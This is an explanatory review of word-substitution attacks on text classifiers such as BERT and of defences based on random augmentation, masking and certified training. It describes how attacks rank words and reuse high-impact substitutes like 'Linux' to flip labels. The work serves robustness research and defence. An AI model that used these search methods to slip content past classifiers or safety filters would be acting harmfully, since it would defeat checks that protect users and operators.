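# Data augmentation as a defence against word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: random, gradient-based and mixed schemes

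## What is a word-substitution attack, and how is resistance to it measured?

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or one of four topics for a news story. A word-substitution attack replaces one or more words so that the classifier gets the label wrong, even though the true label, the one a human reader would give, has not changed. Spammers were doing something similar by 2004, adding innocuous words to their emails to get past filters. Among more recent uses of classifiers, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, mention checking whether a chatbot is giving financial advice or leaking sensitive information.

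A neural classifier first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word or word piece in a text. Its layers then use the sequence of embeddings to compute a probability for every label, and the classifier predicts the most probable one. During training, a loss function compares these probabilities with the correct label. The usual loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ of a text $x$. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

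The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number on which the loss depends. Training uses these slopes to adjust the classifier's parameters so that the loss gets smaller. An attacker can calculate the slopes for the embeddings instead, to find the direction in which a small shift would raise the loss fastest. This is harder to exploit in text than in images because language is discrete. An image with a slightly changed pixel is still an image, but a slightly shifted embedding almost never matches the embedding of another word.

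Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) attacked a film review in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. The review begins "Ah man this movie was funny as hell, yet strange" and ends by recommending the film. Their classifier labelled it positive with 96.72% confidence. When they replaced "funny" with "laughable" and changed nothing else, the classifier labelled it negative with 74.78% confidence. "Laughable" is less kind than "funny", but the review still recommends the film. Their news example is less debatable, because replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" in a story about South Korean uranium experiments changed the label from Science and Technology to World without changing what the story is about.

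### The attacker's problem

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ a text with true label $y$, which $f$ labels correctly. The attacker wants a text $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon.$$

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences by Li, Xu and colleagues, gives this definition. Sim scores how close two texts are in meaning, and $\varepsilon$ is the lowest score the attacker may accept. Most studies compute Sim with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

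The similarity condition is only a stand-in for the real requirement that the true label stay the same, which no formula can check. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives a simple example of failure, in which a language model may propose replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". The new sentence is fluent and grammatical, but it reverses the opinion, so a classifier that now labels it "negative" is correct.

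Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the classifier. A black-box attacker can submit texts and see the output probabilities, but not the classifier's parameters. A white-box attacker can also see the parameters and use them to compute gradients. Whoever trains the classifier has white-box access, so a defender can use gradients even when defending against a black-box attacker.

### How attacks search

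An attacker cannot feasibly try every variant of a text. If the text has $N$ words and each word has $M$ possible substitutes, every position offers $M+1$ choices, because the attacker can also leave the word unchanged. Excluding the original text, that makes $(M+1)^N - 1$ variants, as Yoo and Qi (2021) note in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word has about $1.4 \times 10^{34}$ variants.

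Attacks usually take a shortcut. The attacker first ranks the positions by how heavily the classifier relies on each word, typically by deleting or masking one word at a time and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. The attacker then tries substitutes at each position in ranked order, discarding any that fail the similarity test or have the wrong part of speech. If a substitute flips the label, the attack ends. If none does, the attacker keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next position.

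This greedy search takes on the order of $M \times N$ trials, or about 1,000 for the 20-word review. In practice it often takes far fewer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needed 166 queries on average for film reviews of about that length. However, a greedy search can miss substitutions that only work in combination. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that a text is safe, and every robustness figure obtained this way slightly overstates the classifier's resistance.

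The attacks that recur in work on defences differ mostly in where the substitutes come from. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, distinguish synonym lists, neighbours in an embedding space and the predictions of a language model, among other sources. Five attacks matter here:

- TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, takes up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space adjusted to keep synonyms close together.
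- PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and swaps names for other names of the same type.
- BAE, the attack of Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides the word and takes the guesses of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words; it can also insert new words.
- BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) present in *BERT-ATTACK*, also uses BERT's guesses but leaves the original word visible, which keeps the guesses closer to its meaning.
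- CLARE, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, fills in masks with a language model and can replace a word, insert one or merge two neighbours.

### Measuring resistance

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change them. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attacker finds a misclassified version.

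*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation of TextAttack, a software library for running such attacks, gives a worked example with 200 texts. The classifier mislabels 43 of them before the attack, so its clean accuracy is 157/200, or 78.5%. The software attacks only the 157 texts that the classifier labels correctly. It changes the classifier's label on 128 and fails on 29. The attack success rate is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%.

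When all the figures come from the same texts, one equation ties them together:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Neither robustness figure means much without clean accuracy beside it. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is useless, but no attack on it ever succeeds. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its accuracy is 50% both with and without an attack, far above the 14.5% under attack in the example. The two figures also don't measure how many different words would have flipped a text. Two newer measures, κ and ρ, fill that gap for single-word changes.

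### The datasets and models

Most of the evidence comes from seven datasets. The average text lengths below are from Jin and colleagues, except those for SST-2 and HATE, which are from Xu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | News stories: World, Sports, Business, or Science and Technology | 43 |
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews: positive or negative | 20 |
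| SST-2 | Sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: positive or negative | 20 |
| HATE | Short texts: hate speech or not | 23 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews: positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews: positive or negative | 152 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs: the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | 8 (second sentence) |

The classifiers are mostly BERT and models derived from it. BERT learns general patterns of language by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Its base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster model distilled from BERT. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but improves how it learns from raw text.

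### Why figures from different papers do not line up

The denominator of the attack success rate is not always clear. Xu and colleagues divide successful attacks by the number of test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Yoo and Qi divide by "total attacks", which seems to be a larger number. If "total attacks" included all 200 texts in the worked example above, the success rate would drop from 81.5% to 64%.

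Yoo and Qi's results suggest that their success rate excludes texts the classifier had already misclassified. They report that TextFooler succeeded 97.5% of the time on SNLI against a BERT classifier whose clean accuracy there was only 90.3%. An attack can't cause an error on a text the classifier already gets wrong, so a rate that counted every sampled text could hardly exceed clean accuracy by that much. Yoo and Qi also ran TextFooler with the TextAttack library, which skips misclassified texts. The two definitions are therefore probably equivalent, despite the wording.

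The numerator is where the real trouble lies. Xu and colleagues count a success only if the altered sentence scores above 0.8 on similarity to the original. Other studies set the bar elsewhere, or restrict the attacker in other ways. Here is how TextFooler fares against an undefended BERT classifier on AG News in four papers:

| Study | Attack success rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 86.7% (calculated from a fall in accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%) | TextFooler as first published |
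| Li and colleagues (defence benchmark) | 79.6% | Similarity of at least 0.84, with limits on queries and altered words |
| Xu and colleagues | 65.2% | Similarity above 0.8 |
| Li and colleagues (CLARE) | 56.1% | Texts of length 100 or less |

The rates differ by 30 points even though the attack, the dataset and the type of classifier are the same throughout. If someone used the first figure as the "before" rate and the third study's success rate against a defended classifier as the "after" rate, more than 20 points of the apparent improvement would come from differences between the studies rather than from the defence.

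The similarity threshold explains part of the spread. In the original experiment, the altered AG News texts had an average similarity of only 0.57, so a cut-off of 0.8 would have disqualified many of them. But the threshold can't explain all of it, because the benchmark uses a stricter one than Xu and colleagues and still reports a higher success rate. Something else must differ, perhaps the way the software applies the similarity test or the trained classifiers themselves. Results also vary on MR, where TextFooler left BERT with 11.5% accuracy in the original paper and 30.7% when Garg and Ramakrishnan ran it with a threshold of 0.8.

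In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the changes often altered the text's meaning and that 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the constraints to match human judgement, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. A large share of the successes originally reported were therefore texts that a careful reader would have rejected.

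Later human checks found the same problem, but to a lesser degree. Xu and colleagues asked annotators whether sentences altered by TextFooler kept their original label, and found that 80% did on AG News but only 69% on MR. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes measuring sentence similarity as a problem with no commonly accepted solution, and reports an estimate of the "real" attack success rate alongside the automatic one.

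A robustness figure also depends on the attack and the rules it follows. Yoo and Qi measured success rates of 60.5% for BAE, 85.0% for TextFooler and 87.5% for PWWS against the same undefended BERT classifier for IMDB. Reliable comparisons come from within a single study that runs the same attack under the same settings against a classifier with the defence and one without it.

### Where data augmentation fits in

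Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training texts to the training data, each with the label of its original. For the film review above, the defender would add the version with "laughable", label it positive and train on both. Yoo and Qi point out that adversarial training is augmentation with deliberately hard examples, which come from attacks on the classifier itself.

Data augmentation leaves the classifier's architecture unchanged and adds computation only during training. Some other defences depend on the architecture, because they calculate layer by layer how far a substitution could move the output. Others filter or rewrite each text before it reaches the classifier, for instance by removing words that are improbable in their context or by mapping synonyms to a common form. Xu and colleagues object that these steps slow down every classification.

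Augmentation can fail because it assumes that a text's label stays correct after its words are changed. If a copy reads "the food was bad" but keeps the label "positive", the classifier learns from a labelling error. A 20-word review can also have $10^{34}$ variants, so a training set can hold only a tiny fraction of them, and the defence depends heavily on which ones the defender picks.

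## How often can a single changed word flip a classifier?

One-word changes are few enough to check exhaustively. BERT's vocabulary holds about 30,000 words and word pieces, so a 20-word review has about 600,000 variants that differ from it in exactly one word, far fewer than $10^{34}$. If many successful attacks change only one word, a defender can concentrate the augmented data on these variants.

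Many successful attacks change only one word. Xu and colleagues ran three existing attacks on an undefended BERT classifier and counted the successes that changed a single word. In the table below, the last column is the product of the two before it.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate | Successes that changed one word | One-word successes among all attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11% |
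| AG News | BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 7% |
| AG News | CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 33% |
| MR | TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36% |
| MR | BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 28% |
| MR | CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 60% |

Kalyan Veeramachaneni, the senior author, put the finding more strongly in MIT News, saying that "most of the time, this was just a one-word change" (Chandler, 2025, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*). That is true of BAE and CLARE on MR, but not of the other four combinations.

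The table still understates how often changing one word can flip a classifier. A greedy attack can change three words when changing one different word would have been enough. These attacks also consider only substitutes that resemble the original word or fit its context. SP-Attack, built by Xu and colleagues, may change only one word but can replace it with a word of any meaning. It succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR texts, which is close to CLARE's success rates.

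Misinformation classifiers provide independent evidence. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used a search that keeps several partly altered texts at once, which helps it find small changes that a greedy search would miss. The paper's counts imply that about 2,350 of its 6,503 successful attacks (36%) changed only one word. One-word changes were the most common kind, but they were not the majority, as the paper claims they were.

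The same words also kept turning up. "Facts" appeared in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488. Xu and colleagues had noticed something similar on AG News, where the classifier repeatedly labelled business stories as technology when "online" was inserted. An attacker who knows such a word can try it first and avoid most of the queries. The idea goes back to Lei Xu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, which describes an attack that replaces one word with a "high-adversarial-capacity" word. Finding these words systematically requires a score for each word in the vocabulary.

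### Flip capability and single-word robustness

Let $D^+$ be the set of training sentences that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and let $V$ be its vocabulary. For each sentence $x_i$ in $D^+$ and word $w_j$ in $V$, let $A_{ij} = 1$ if replacing just one word of $x_i$ with $w_j$, in at least one position, makes $f$ label the sentence incorrectly, and let $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise.

The flip capability of a word, κ, is the share of sentences that the word can flip:

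$$\kappa(w_j) = \frac{1}{|D^+|} \sum_i A_{ij}.$$

The single-word robustness of the classifier, ρ, is the share of sentence and word pairs in which the word cannot flip the sentence at any position:

$$\rho(f) = \frac{1}{|D^+| \, |V|} \sum_{i,j} (1 - A_{ij}).$$

Here is an invented example with three sentences and a vocabulary of four words:

| Sentence (true label) | never | brilliant | table | dull |
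|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a warm and funny film" (positive) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "the plot drags badly" (negative) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "an uneven but likeable comedy" (positive) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **κ** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Seven of the twelve cells are 0, so ρ is 7/12, or about 58%. The four κ values average 5/12, and the two numbers add up to 1. This always happens, because averaging the columns and then averaging the results gives the average of the whole table:

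$$\rho(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_j \frac{1}{|D^+|} \sum_i A_{ij} = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_j \kappa(w_j).$$

Attack success rate can't replace ρ because it measures only whether any word flips a sentence, while ρ depends on how many words do. In the example, every sentence has at least one word that flips it, so an attacker who may use any of the four words succeeds 100% of the time. If a defender retrains the classifier so that "never" no longer flips anything, ρ rises from 58% to 75%, but the attacker still succeeds 100% of the time with "dull", "brilliant" and "table".

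### What the brute-force measurement found

Xu and colleagues computed κ exactly for BERT classifiers on AG News and MR by trying every word at every position, which means about 1.3 million variants for a 43-word news story. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, this took 720 seconds per sentence and 197 hours in total for AG News, and 415 seconds per sentence and 115 hours in total for MR. These figures imply about 1,000 sentences per dataset.

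| | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that 95% of words can flip, at least | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| Mean κ (calculated from ρ) | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Share of sentences that the top 0.1% of words can flip | 38.7% | 49.4% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

Even with a ρ of 90.9%, many single-word changes can flip a classifier's label because the vocabulary is large. On average, about 2,700 different words can flip the label of a given AG News sentence, and about 4,900 can do so for an MR sentence.

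Most flips come from ordinary words. If 95% of words each flip at least 6.5% of AG News sentences, that minimum alone accounts for more than two-thirds of all flips, and the same calculation on MR gives nearly three-quarters. Almost any word can flip one film review in eight, probably because a replacement also removes a word, and the definition of κ lets the attacker choose which. In the invented example, "table" flips the third sentence by replacing "likeable", which leaves nothing favourable in "an uneven but table comedy". A reader might no longer call that review positive either. Some of the minimum flip rate therefore probably comes from sentences whose label depends on a single word, and not all of it should be counted as a defect in the classifier.

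Xu and colleagues write that the top 0.1% of words, about 30 words, can change "as much as" 38.7% of AG News examples. But they also report that one word, "Linux", flips 49%, so 38.7% can't be the maximum. It may be a level that all of the top words reach, or their average.

Chandler's article turns the finding into a different and much larger claim, that one-tenth of 1% of the vocabulary "could account for almost half of all these reversals". The number probably comes from the 49.4% on MR, which is the share of *sentences* that such a word can flip. These words account for a tiny share of all *flips*. Even if each of them could flip every sentence in the dataset, they would supply only 0.6% of the flips on MR (0.1/16.2) and 1.1% on AG News (0.1/9.1). At the measured values of κ, the shares are about 0.3% and 0.4%. The top words matter because an attacker can reuse them on many sentences,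 but thousands of other words would also have worked on many of those sentences.

### A cheaper estimate

Nobody is going to spend 197 GPU hours every time they retrain a classifier, and both measures depend on the dataset and the classifier, so they have to be computed afresh for each pair. Xu and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, which they call the efficient upper bound algorithm. For each sentence it works as follows:

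1. Make one copy of the sentence for each position, with a mask in place of the word there. Run each copy through the classifier and compute the gradient at the mask.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every word in the vocabulary and every position, how probable the correct label would be with that word in place of the mask. This is a linear estimate that costs one inner product per substitution, so the classifier itself runs only once per position.
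3. Sort the substitutions from the lowest estimated probability to the highest and test them on the real classifier in that order. Stop after $m$ failures in a row.
4. Sort the remaining words by how many other sentences with the same label they have already flipped. Test each at its most promising position, and again stop after $m$ failures in a row.

The last step retries words that worked on earlier texts, because successful words recur. A word that has flipped the classifier's label on hundreds of business stories is worth trying on the next one, even if the linear estimate ranked it low.

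The algorithm counts a flip only after the real classifier has produced a wrong label, so every flip it counts is real. It can miss some flips, because it treats everything it hasn't tested as a failure. The estimated κ is therefore never higher than the true κ, and since ρ is 1 minus the mean κ, the estimated ρ is never lower than the true ρ. A larger $m$ narrows the gap, and with no stopping rule the result is exact. Xu and colleagues tried values of $m$ from 128 to 2,048. They also tried two variants, one that skips the masks and takes gradients from the original sentence, and one that tests each word only at its best position. For the same computing time, the full version came closest to the brute-force result.

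For undefended BERT, their estimates on 1,000 training sentences are 91.5% for AG News and 86.4% for MR, compared with exact values of 90.9% and 83.8%. If the two samples are comparable, the shortcut finds about 93% of the flips on AG News and 84% on MR.

Because the estimated ρ is an upper bound, it can overstate the classifier's robustness. It could also mislead in a comparison, because if a defence made the linear estimate less accurate, the search would find fewer flips and the estimated ρ would rise even if the true ρ had not changed. Attack success rates are a useful check on this, particularly for attacks that don't use gradients.

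The shortcut makes it practical to measure ρ on test sentences and on more datasets. These are the estimates for undefended BERT classifiers:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences | Words that flip an average test sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 91.5% | 90.1% | about 3,000 |
| MR | 87.7% | 86.4% | 77.2% | about 6,800 |
| SST-2 | 80.6% | 74.7% | 76.6% | about 7,000 |
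| HATE | 94.5% | 72.6% | 71.4% | about 8,600 |

The hate-speech classifier has the best clean accuracy of the four and the worst ρ. Its clean accuracy is almost the same as the AG News classifier's, but nearly three times as many words can flip its prediction on an average sentence. On MR, ρ is nine points lower on test sentences than on training sentences, so measuring it only on the training set would overstate that classifier's robustness.

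### What the strongest words have in common

"Linux" flips the classifier's prediction for more than 49% of AG News stories, even though a stray mention of it rarely changes what a story is about. AG News has equal numbers of stories in its four classes, and the word presumably pushes predictions towards Science and Technology. If it flips no stories that already belong there, it must flip about two-thirds of the rest. The classifier seems to have learned that the word almost always came with one label in training, so its presence can outweigh the rest of the text. "Online" in business stories looks like a milder case of the same problem.

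On MR the strongest words are mostly negative, such as "never", and it's much less clear that the flips are classifier errors. "The jokes are always funny" and "the jokes are never funny" differ by one word and deserve different labels. Half of the reviews in MR are positive, so a word that flipped every positive review and no negative one would have a κ of 50%. The top words are close to that, at 49.4%. Some of those flips must be correct, because the substitution changed the sentence's meaning.

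κ can't separate the two cases, because its definition requires only a wrong label. The altered sentence need not be fluent, or similar to the original, or even grammatical. This makes κ an overestimate of how many usable attacks a word offers, and ρ correspondingly harsh on the classifier.

SP-Attack gives some idea of how often a one-word change still works when those requirements apply. It takes the 50 words with the highest κ, tries them at all positions, and collects up to 50 altered sentences that the classifier gets wrong. It then picks the one with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. Its success rates of 82.7% and 93.5% already take the similarity threshold into account. Human annotators judged that 87% of the altered sentences on AG News and 93% on MR kept their original label. The MR figure is surprisingly high for an attack that uses words like "never". Perhaps,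 with so many candidates, the attack can usually find a position where the word doesn't negate the verdict. Most sentences have at least one usable one-word attack, even though many of the flips counted in κ are not usable.

Without such a filter the results can be much worse. Human raters examined a sample of the altered texts from Fazla and colleagues, some with more than one change, and found that only 7% kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. In one text, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Meaning was hard to preserve in this sample because all the texts came from a fact-checking task, where one noun can decide whether a claim is true, and 96% of them targeted a classifier that had already undergone adversarial training.

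A sports story with "Linux" in it, still labelled as sports, is a good training example for a defender because it teaches the classifier to rely less on that word. But putting "never" into a favourable review can reverse its meaning, so the example may be mislabelled if it keeps the positive label.

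## What does training on random word replacements teach?

A defender who uses random augmentation doesn't search for words like "Linux" or try to avoid words like "never". For each training text, the defender takes four steps:

1. Pick a position at random.
2. Draw a replacement at random.
3. Keep the text's original label.
4. Train the classifier on the altered text, usually alongside unaltered ones.

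Some schemes change one word per text and others change many. They also differ in where the replacement comes from:

- The whole vocabulary, as in the version that Xu and colleagues use. "A warm and funny film" might become "a warm and gravel film". The defender doesn't have to guess which words an attacker will choose, but most of the altered sentences are nonsense and some no longer fit their label.
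- A synonym set, which might give "a warm and amusing film". The text stays readable and the label usually still fits, but the defender trains only on words from this list.
- A mask, which hides "funny" and puts no other word in its place. The classifier then has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

### Random edits for accuracy

*EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) introduced an influential recipe for random edits to improve the accuracy of classifiers trained on small datasets, not to defend them against attacks. It makes each new copy of a sentence with one of four edits, chosen at random: replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms of words already there, swapping words, or deleting words. In one example, synonym replacement turns "a sad, superior human comedy" into "a lamentable, superior human comedy".

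Across five datasets, EDA raised the average accuracy of recurrent and convolutional networks by 3.0 points when the training set had 500 examples, but by only 0.8 points with the full training sets. Changing about 10% of the words worked best. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT, and they did not test any attacks.

To check whether the edits preserve labels, they ran altered test sentences through a trained classifier and found that its internal outputs stayed close to those for the originals. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that ignores the word "not" would give the same result when an edit deletes it, even if the deletion reverses the sentence's meaning. The result also suggests that the edits are easy for the classifier, and sentences that hardly change its outputs can't teach it much about attacks.

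Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, object that deleting words can lose information and mislead the classifier. They insert random punctuation marks instead, and report better accuracy than EDA on all five of their datasets. But inserting punctuation leaves every original word in place, so the classifier never trains on substitutions. EDA is still a common baseline. *SALAD* (2025), for example, compares against it using one altered copy per sentence.

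### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let $R(x)$ be the distribution from which the defender draws altered versions of a text $x$. Random augmentation looks for classifier parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim R(x)} \left[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid x') \right].$$

An attacker needs only one bad version from the set $S(x)$ of permitted ones. To defend against that, the training objective should contain a maximum instead of an average:

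$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x') \right].$$

A classifier can have a low average loss over the permitted versions of a sentence and still have a high loss on the worst one. Suppose a sentence has 1,000 permitted versions, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 999 of them and 0.05 on the last. The average loss is 0.054, while the worst is 3.0. Fixing the bad version would lower the average by only 0.003, so training on random draws provides little pressure to fix it, even though an attacker who finds that version will succeed every time.

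Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, compare random augmentation with adversarial training. One seven-word test sentence has 2,951 variants with up to three typos. Random augmentation trains on one valid variant drawn at random, while adversarial training searches for a variant with a high loss. Both give the original text half the weight.

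A classifier that copes well with random synonyms can still fail badly against synonyms chosen to fool it. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, attacked an undefended recurrent network that labelled 88.8% of IMDB reviews correctly. Repeatedly swapping in random synonyms reduced its accuracy to 80.6%. PWWS, which chooses both the positions and the synonyms by their effect on the classifier, reduced it to 26.3%.

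### How often does a random draw find an error?

The κ values for AG News give a rough estimate of how often a random single-word replacement flips the classifier's prediction. Mean κ is 9.1%, so a random word can flip a random story 9.1% of the time if every position is tried. Random augmentation tries only one position, so its chance of a flip lies between about 0.2% (9.1%/43), if the word works at only one of the story's 43 positions, and 9.1%, if it works at all of them. The true figure is probably nearer 0.2%, because many flips seem to depend on removing a particular word.

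If each draw has the same chance $p$ of causing a flip, the chance of at least one flip in $n$ draws is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Random draws for one story | If the word works at one position | If it works at every position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 32% |
| 10 | 2% | 61% |
| 50 | 10% | 99% |
| 100 | 19% | more than 99.9% |

At the low end, a defender would need about 330 copies of a story for an even chance of getting at least one flip. The table somewhat understates the number of copies needed for a typical sturdy story, because a few fragile stories account for a disproportionate share of the flips.

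Random draws are more useful across a whole training set. AG News has 120,000 training stories, so one draw for each would produce between about 250 and 11,000 errors. A draw that doesn't flip the label can also be useful if it lowers the probability of the correct label, because that raises the loss. Random augmentation can therefore teach a classifier not to depend too heavily on any one word.

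Training on random replacements is much worse at protecting against particular dangerous words. With a vocabulary of 30,000, "Linux" would come up about four times in 120,000 random draws. But an attacker who knows about "Linux" can use 43 queries to try it at every position in a story.

### Random copies against a real attack

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested random augmentation against an attacker who could change every word. Each word had at most eight permitted substitutes, which were its nearest neighbours in an embedding space that keeps antonyms apart. For each training text, they added four altered copies, drawn uniformly from all permitted combinations of substitutions. The attacker used a genetic algorithm that changed and combined a population of 60 altered texts over 40 rounds.

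They compared this with certified training, which aims directly at the worst case. For every word, they compute the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its permitted substitutes. They then calculate, layer by layer, how far the classifier's output could move if each embedding could be anywhere in its box. This gives an upper limit on the loss for every permitted combination at once, and training pushes that limit down. If the limit is low enough, no permitted substitution can change the label. Accuracy under attack came out as follows:

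| Dataset and classifier | Standard training | Random augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% | 34.6% | 70.5% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | 7.9% | 35.2% | 75.0% |
| IMDB, recurrent network | 6.9% | 33.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention model | 40.3% | 70.8% | 73.7% |

Random augmentation helps. It adds 25 to 27 points on IMDB, but certified training adds more than twice as much. On SNLI, random augmentation comes within seven points of certified training for one classifier and within three for the other.

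Text length probably explains much of this difference. In SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence, which averages eight words, whereas a median IMDB review has $10^{31}$ permitted versions. Random changes also tend to cancel out. Suppose each of $n$ substitutions moves the classifier's score by an amount $\delta$, up or down at random. The total shift is typically about $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$, but an attacker who picks only downward moves gets $n\delta$. With four replaceable words, the attacker's shift is twice the random one, and with 100 it is ten times as large. Randomly altered copies of a long review therefore rarely resemble an attack on it.

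Jia and colleagues tried from 1 to 64 augmented copies of each training text, but random augmentation never reached high accuracy under attack on IMDB. Their error analysis also fits the cancellation argument. Augmentation failed to prevent errors that required changes to many words, while certified training nearly eliminated them.

Certified training reduced the convolutional network's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long. The layer-by-layer limits also become loose in deep networks, which makes the method hard to apply to models like BERT. Both defences had an advantage in this comparison, because the defender knew which substitutes the attacker would use.

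### Adding randomness at prediction time

Several later defences train on random changes and also alter each text before classifying it. This makes prediction random as well.

Wang and Wang's Random Substitution Encoding is the simplest method. In each pass through the training data, it replaces a random share of the words in each text with random synonyms, so the classifier sees different versions of the text while the training set stays the same size. At prediction time, it substitutes words in the same way once and classifies the result. On IMDB, the recurrent network kept 82.2% accuracy under the PWWS attack, compared with 26.3% without the defence, and its clean accuracy fell by less than two points.

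*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) introduced a defence that gives every word a perturbation set of up to 100 related words. During training, the defender replaces every word with a random member of its set. At prediction time, the defender makes many copies of the text in the same way, classifies each one and returns the most common label.

This vote allows a guarantee. Let $g(x,c)$ be the share of random copies of $x$ that the classifier labels $c$. When an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the copies change only to the extent that the two words have different perturbation sets. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the set of word $i$ and the set of any of its synonyms, as a fraction of the set's size. Whatever synonyms the attacker chooses, no label's share of the copies can change by more than

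$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i.$$

The prediction is safe if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$. With two replaceable words and an overlap of 90% for each, $q_X$ is 0.19, so a lead of 65 points is well above the required 38. With ten such words, $q_X$ would be 0.65, and the required lead would be 130 points, which is more than the maximum possible lead of 100.

SAFER can still certify long reviews because many of the overlaps between perturbation sets are complete. Ye and colleagues build these sets from chains of synonyms. If a chain has fewer than 100 words, all of its members share the same set, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the random copies. With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews as correctly classified and safe. An ordinary BERT classifier had 91% accuracy on unaltered reviews but 20.1% under attack by TextFooler.

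Larger sets eventually destroy too much information. In a test with a convolutional network, sets of 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and sets of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

The guarantee covers only attackers who use synonyms from the defender's table. In their benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic because a defender can't control which synonyms an attacker uses.

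RanMASK avoids the problem by hiding words instead of replacing them. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, train a classifier on texts with a fixed share of words masked at random. To classify a new text, they make many masked copies and take a vote. If an attacker has changed $d$ of the text's $h$ words and each copy leaves $k$ words visible, the chance that a copy shows none of the changed words is

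$$\binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

If an attacker changes five words in a 40-word news story and 90% of its words are then masked, 57% of the masked copies contain none of the changed words, so most of the votes come from copies the attacker hasn't affected. At 5% masking, every copy contains at least three of the changed words, and 76% contain all five.

Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of AG News stories against any change to five words, using 90% masking. Clean accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% at 40% masking. On SST-2 they managed this for only two words, and only at masking rates that cut clean accuracy by about ten points. At 90% masking the SST-2 classifier was no better than chance. A news story usually contains many words that point to its topic, but a short review may have only one word that shows the reviewer's opinion, and heavy masking nearly always hides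 it.

These certificates are less strict than they look. They depend on how often the classifier is still right when at least one changed word is visible, and Zeng and colleagues estimate this by averaging over random positions, even though an attacker chooses the positions.

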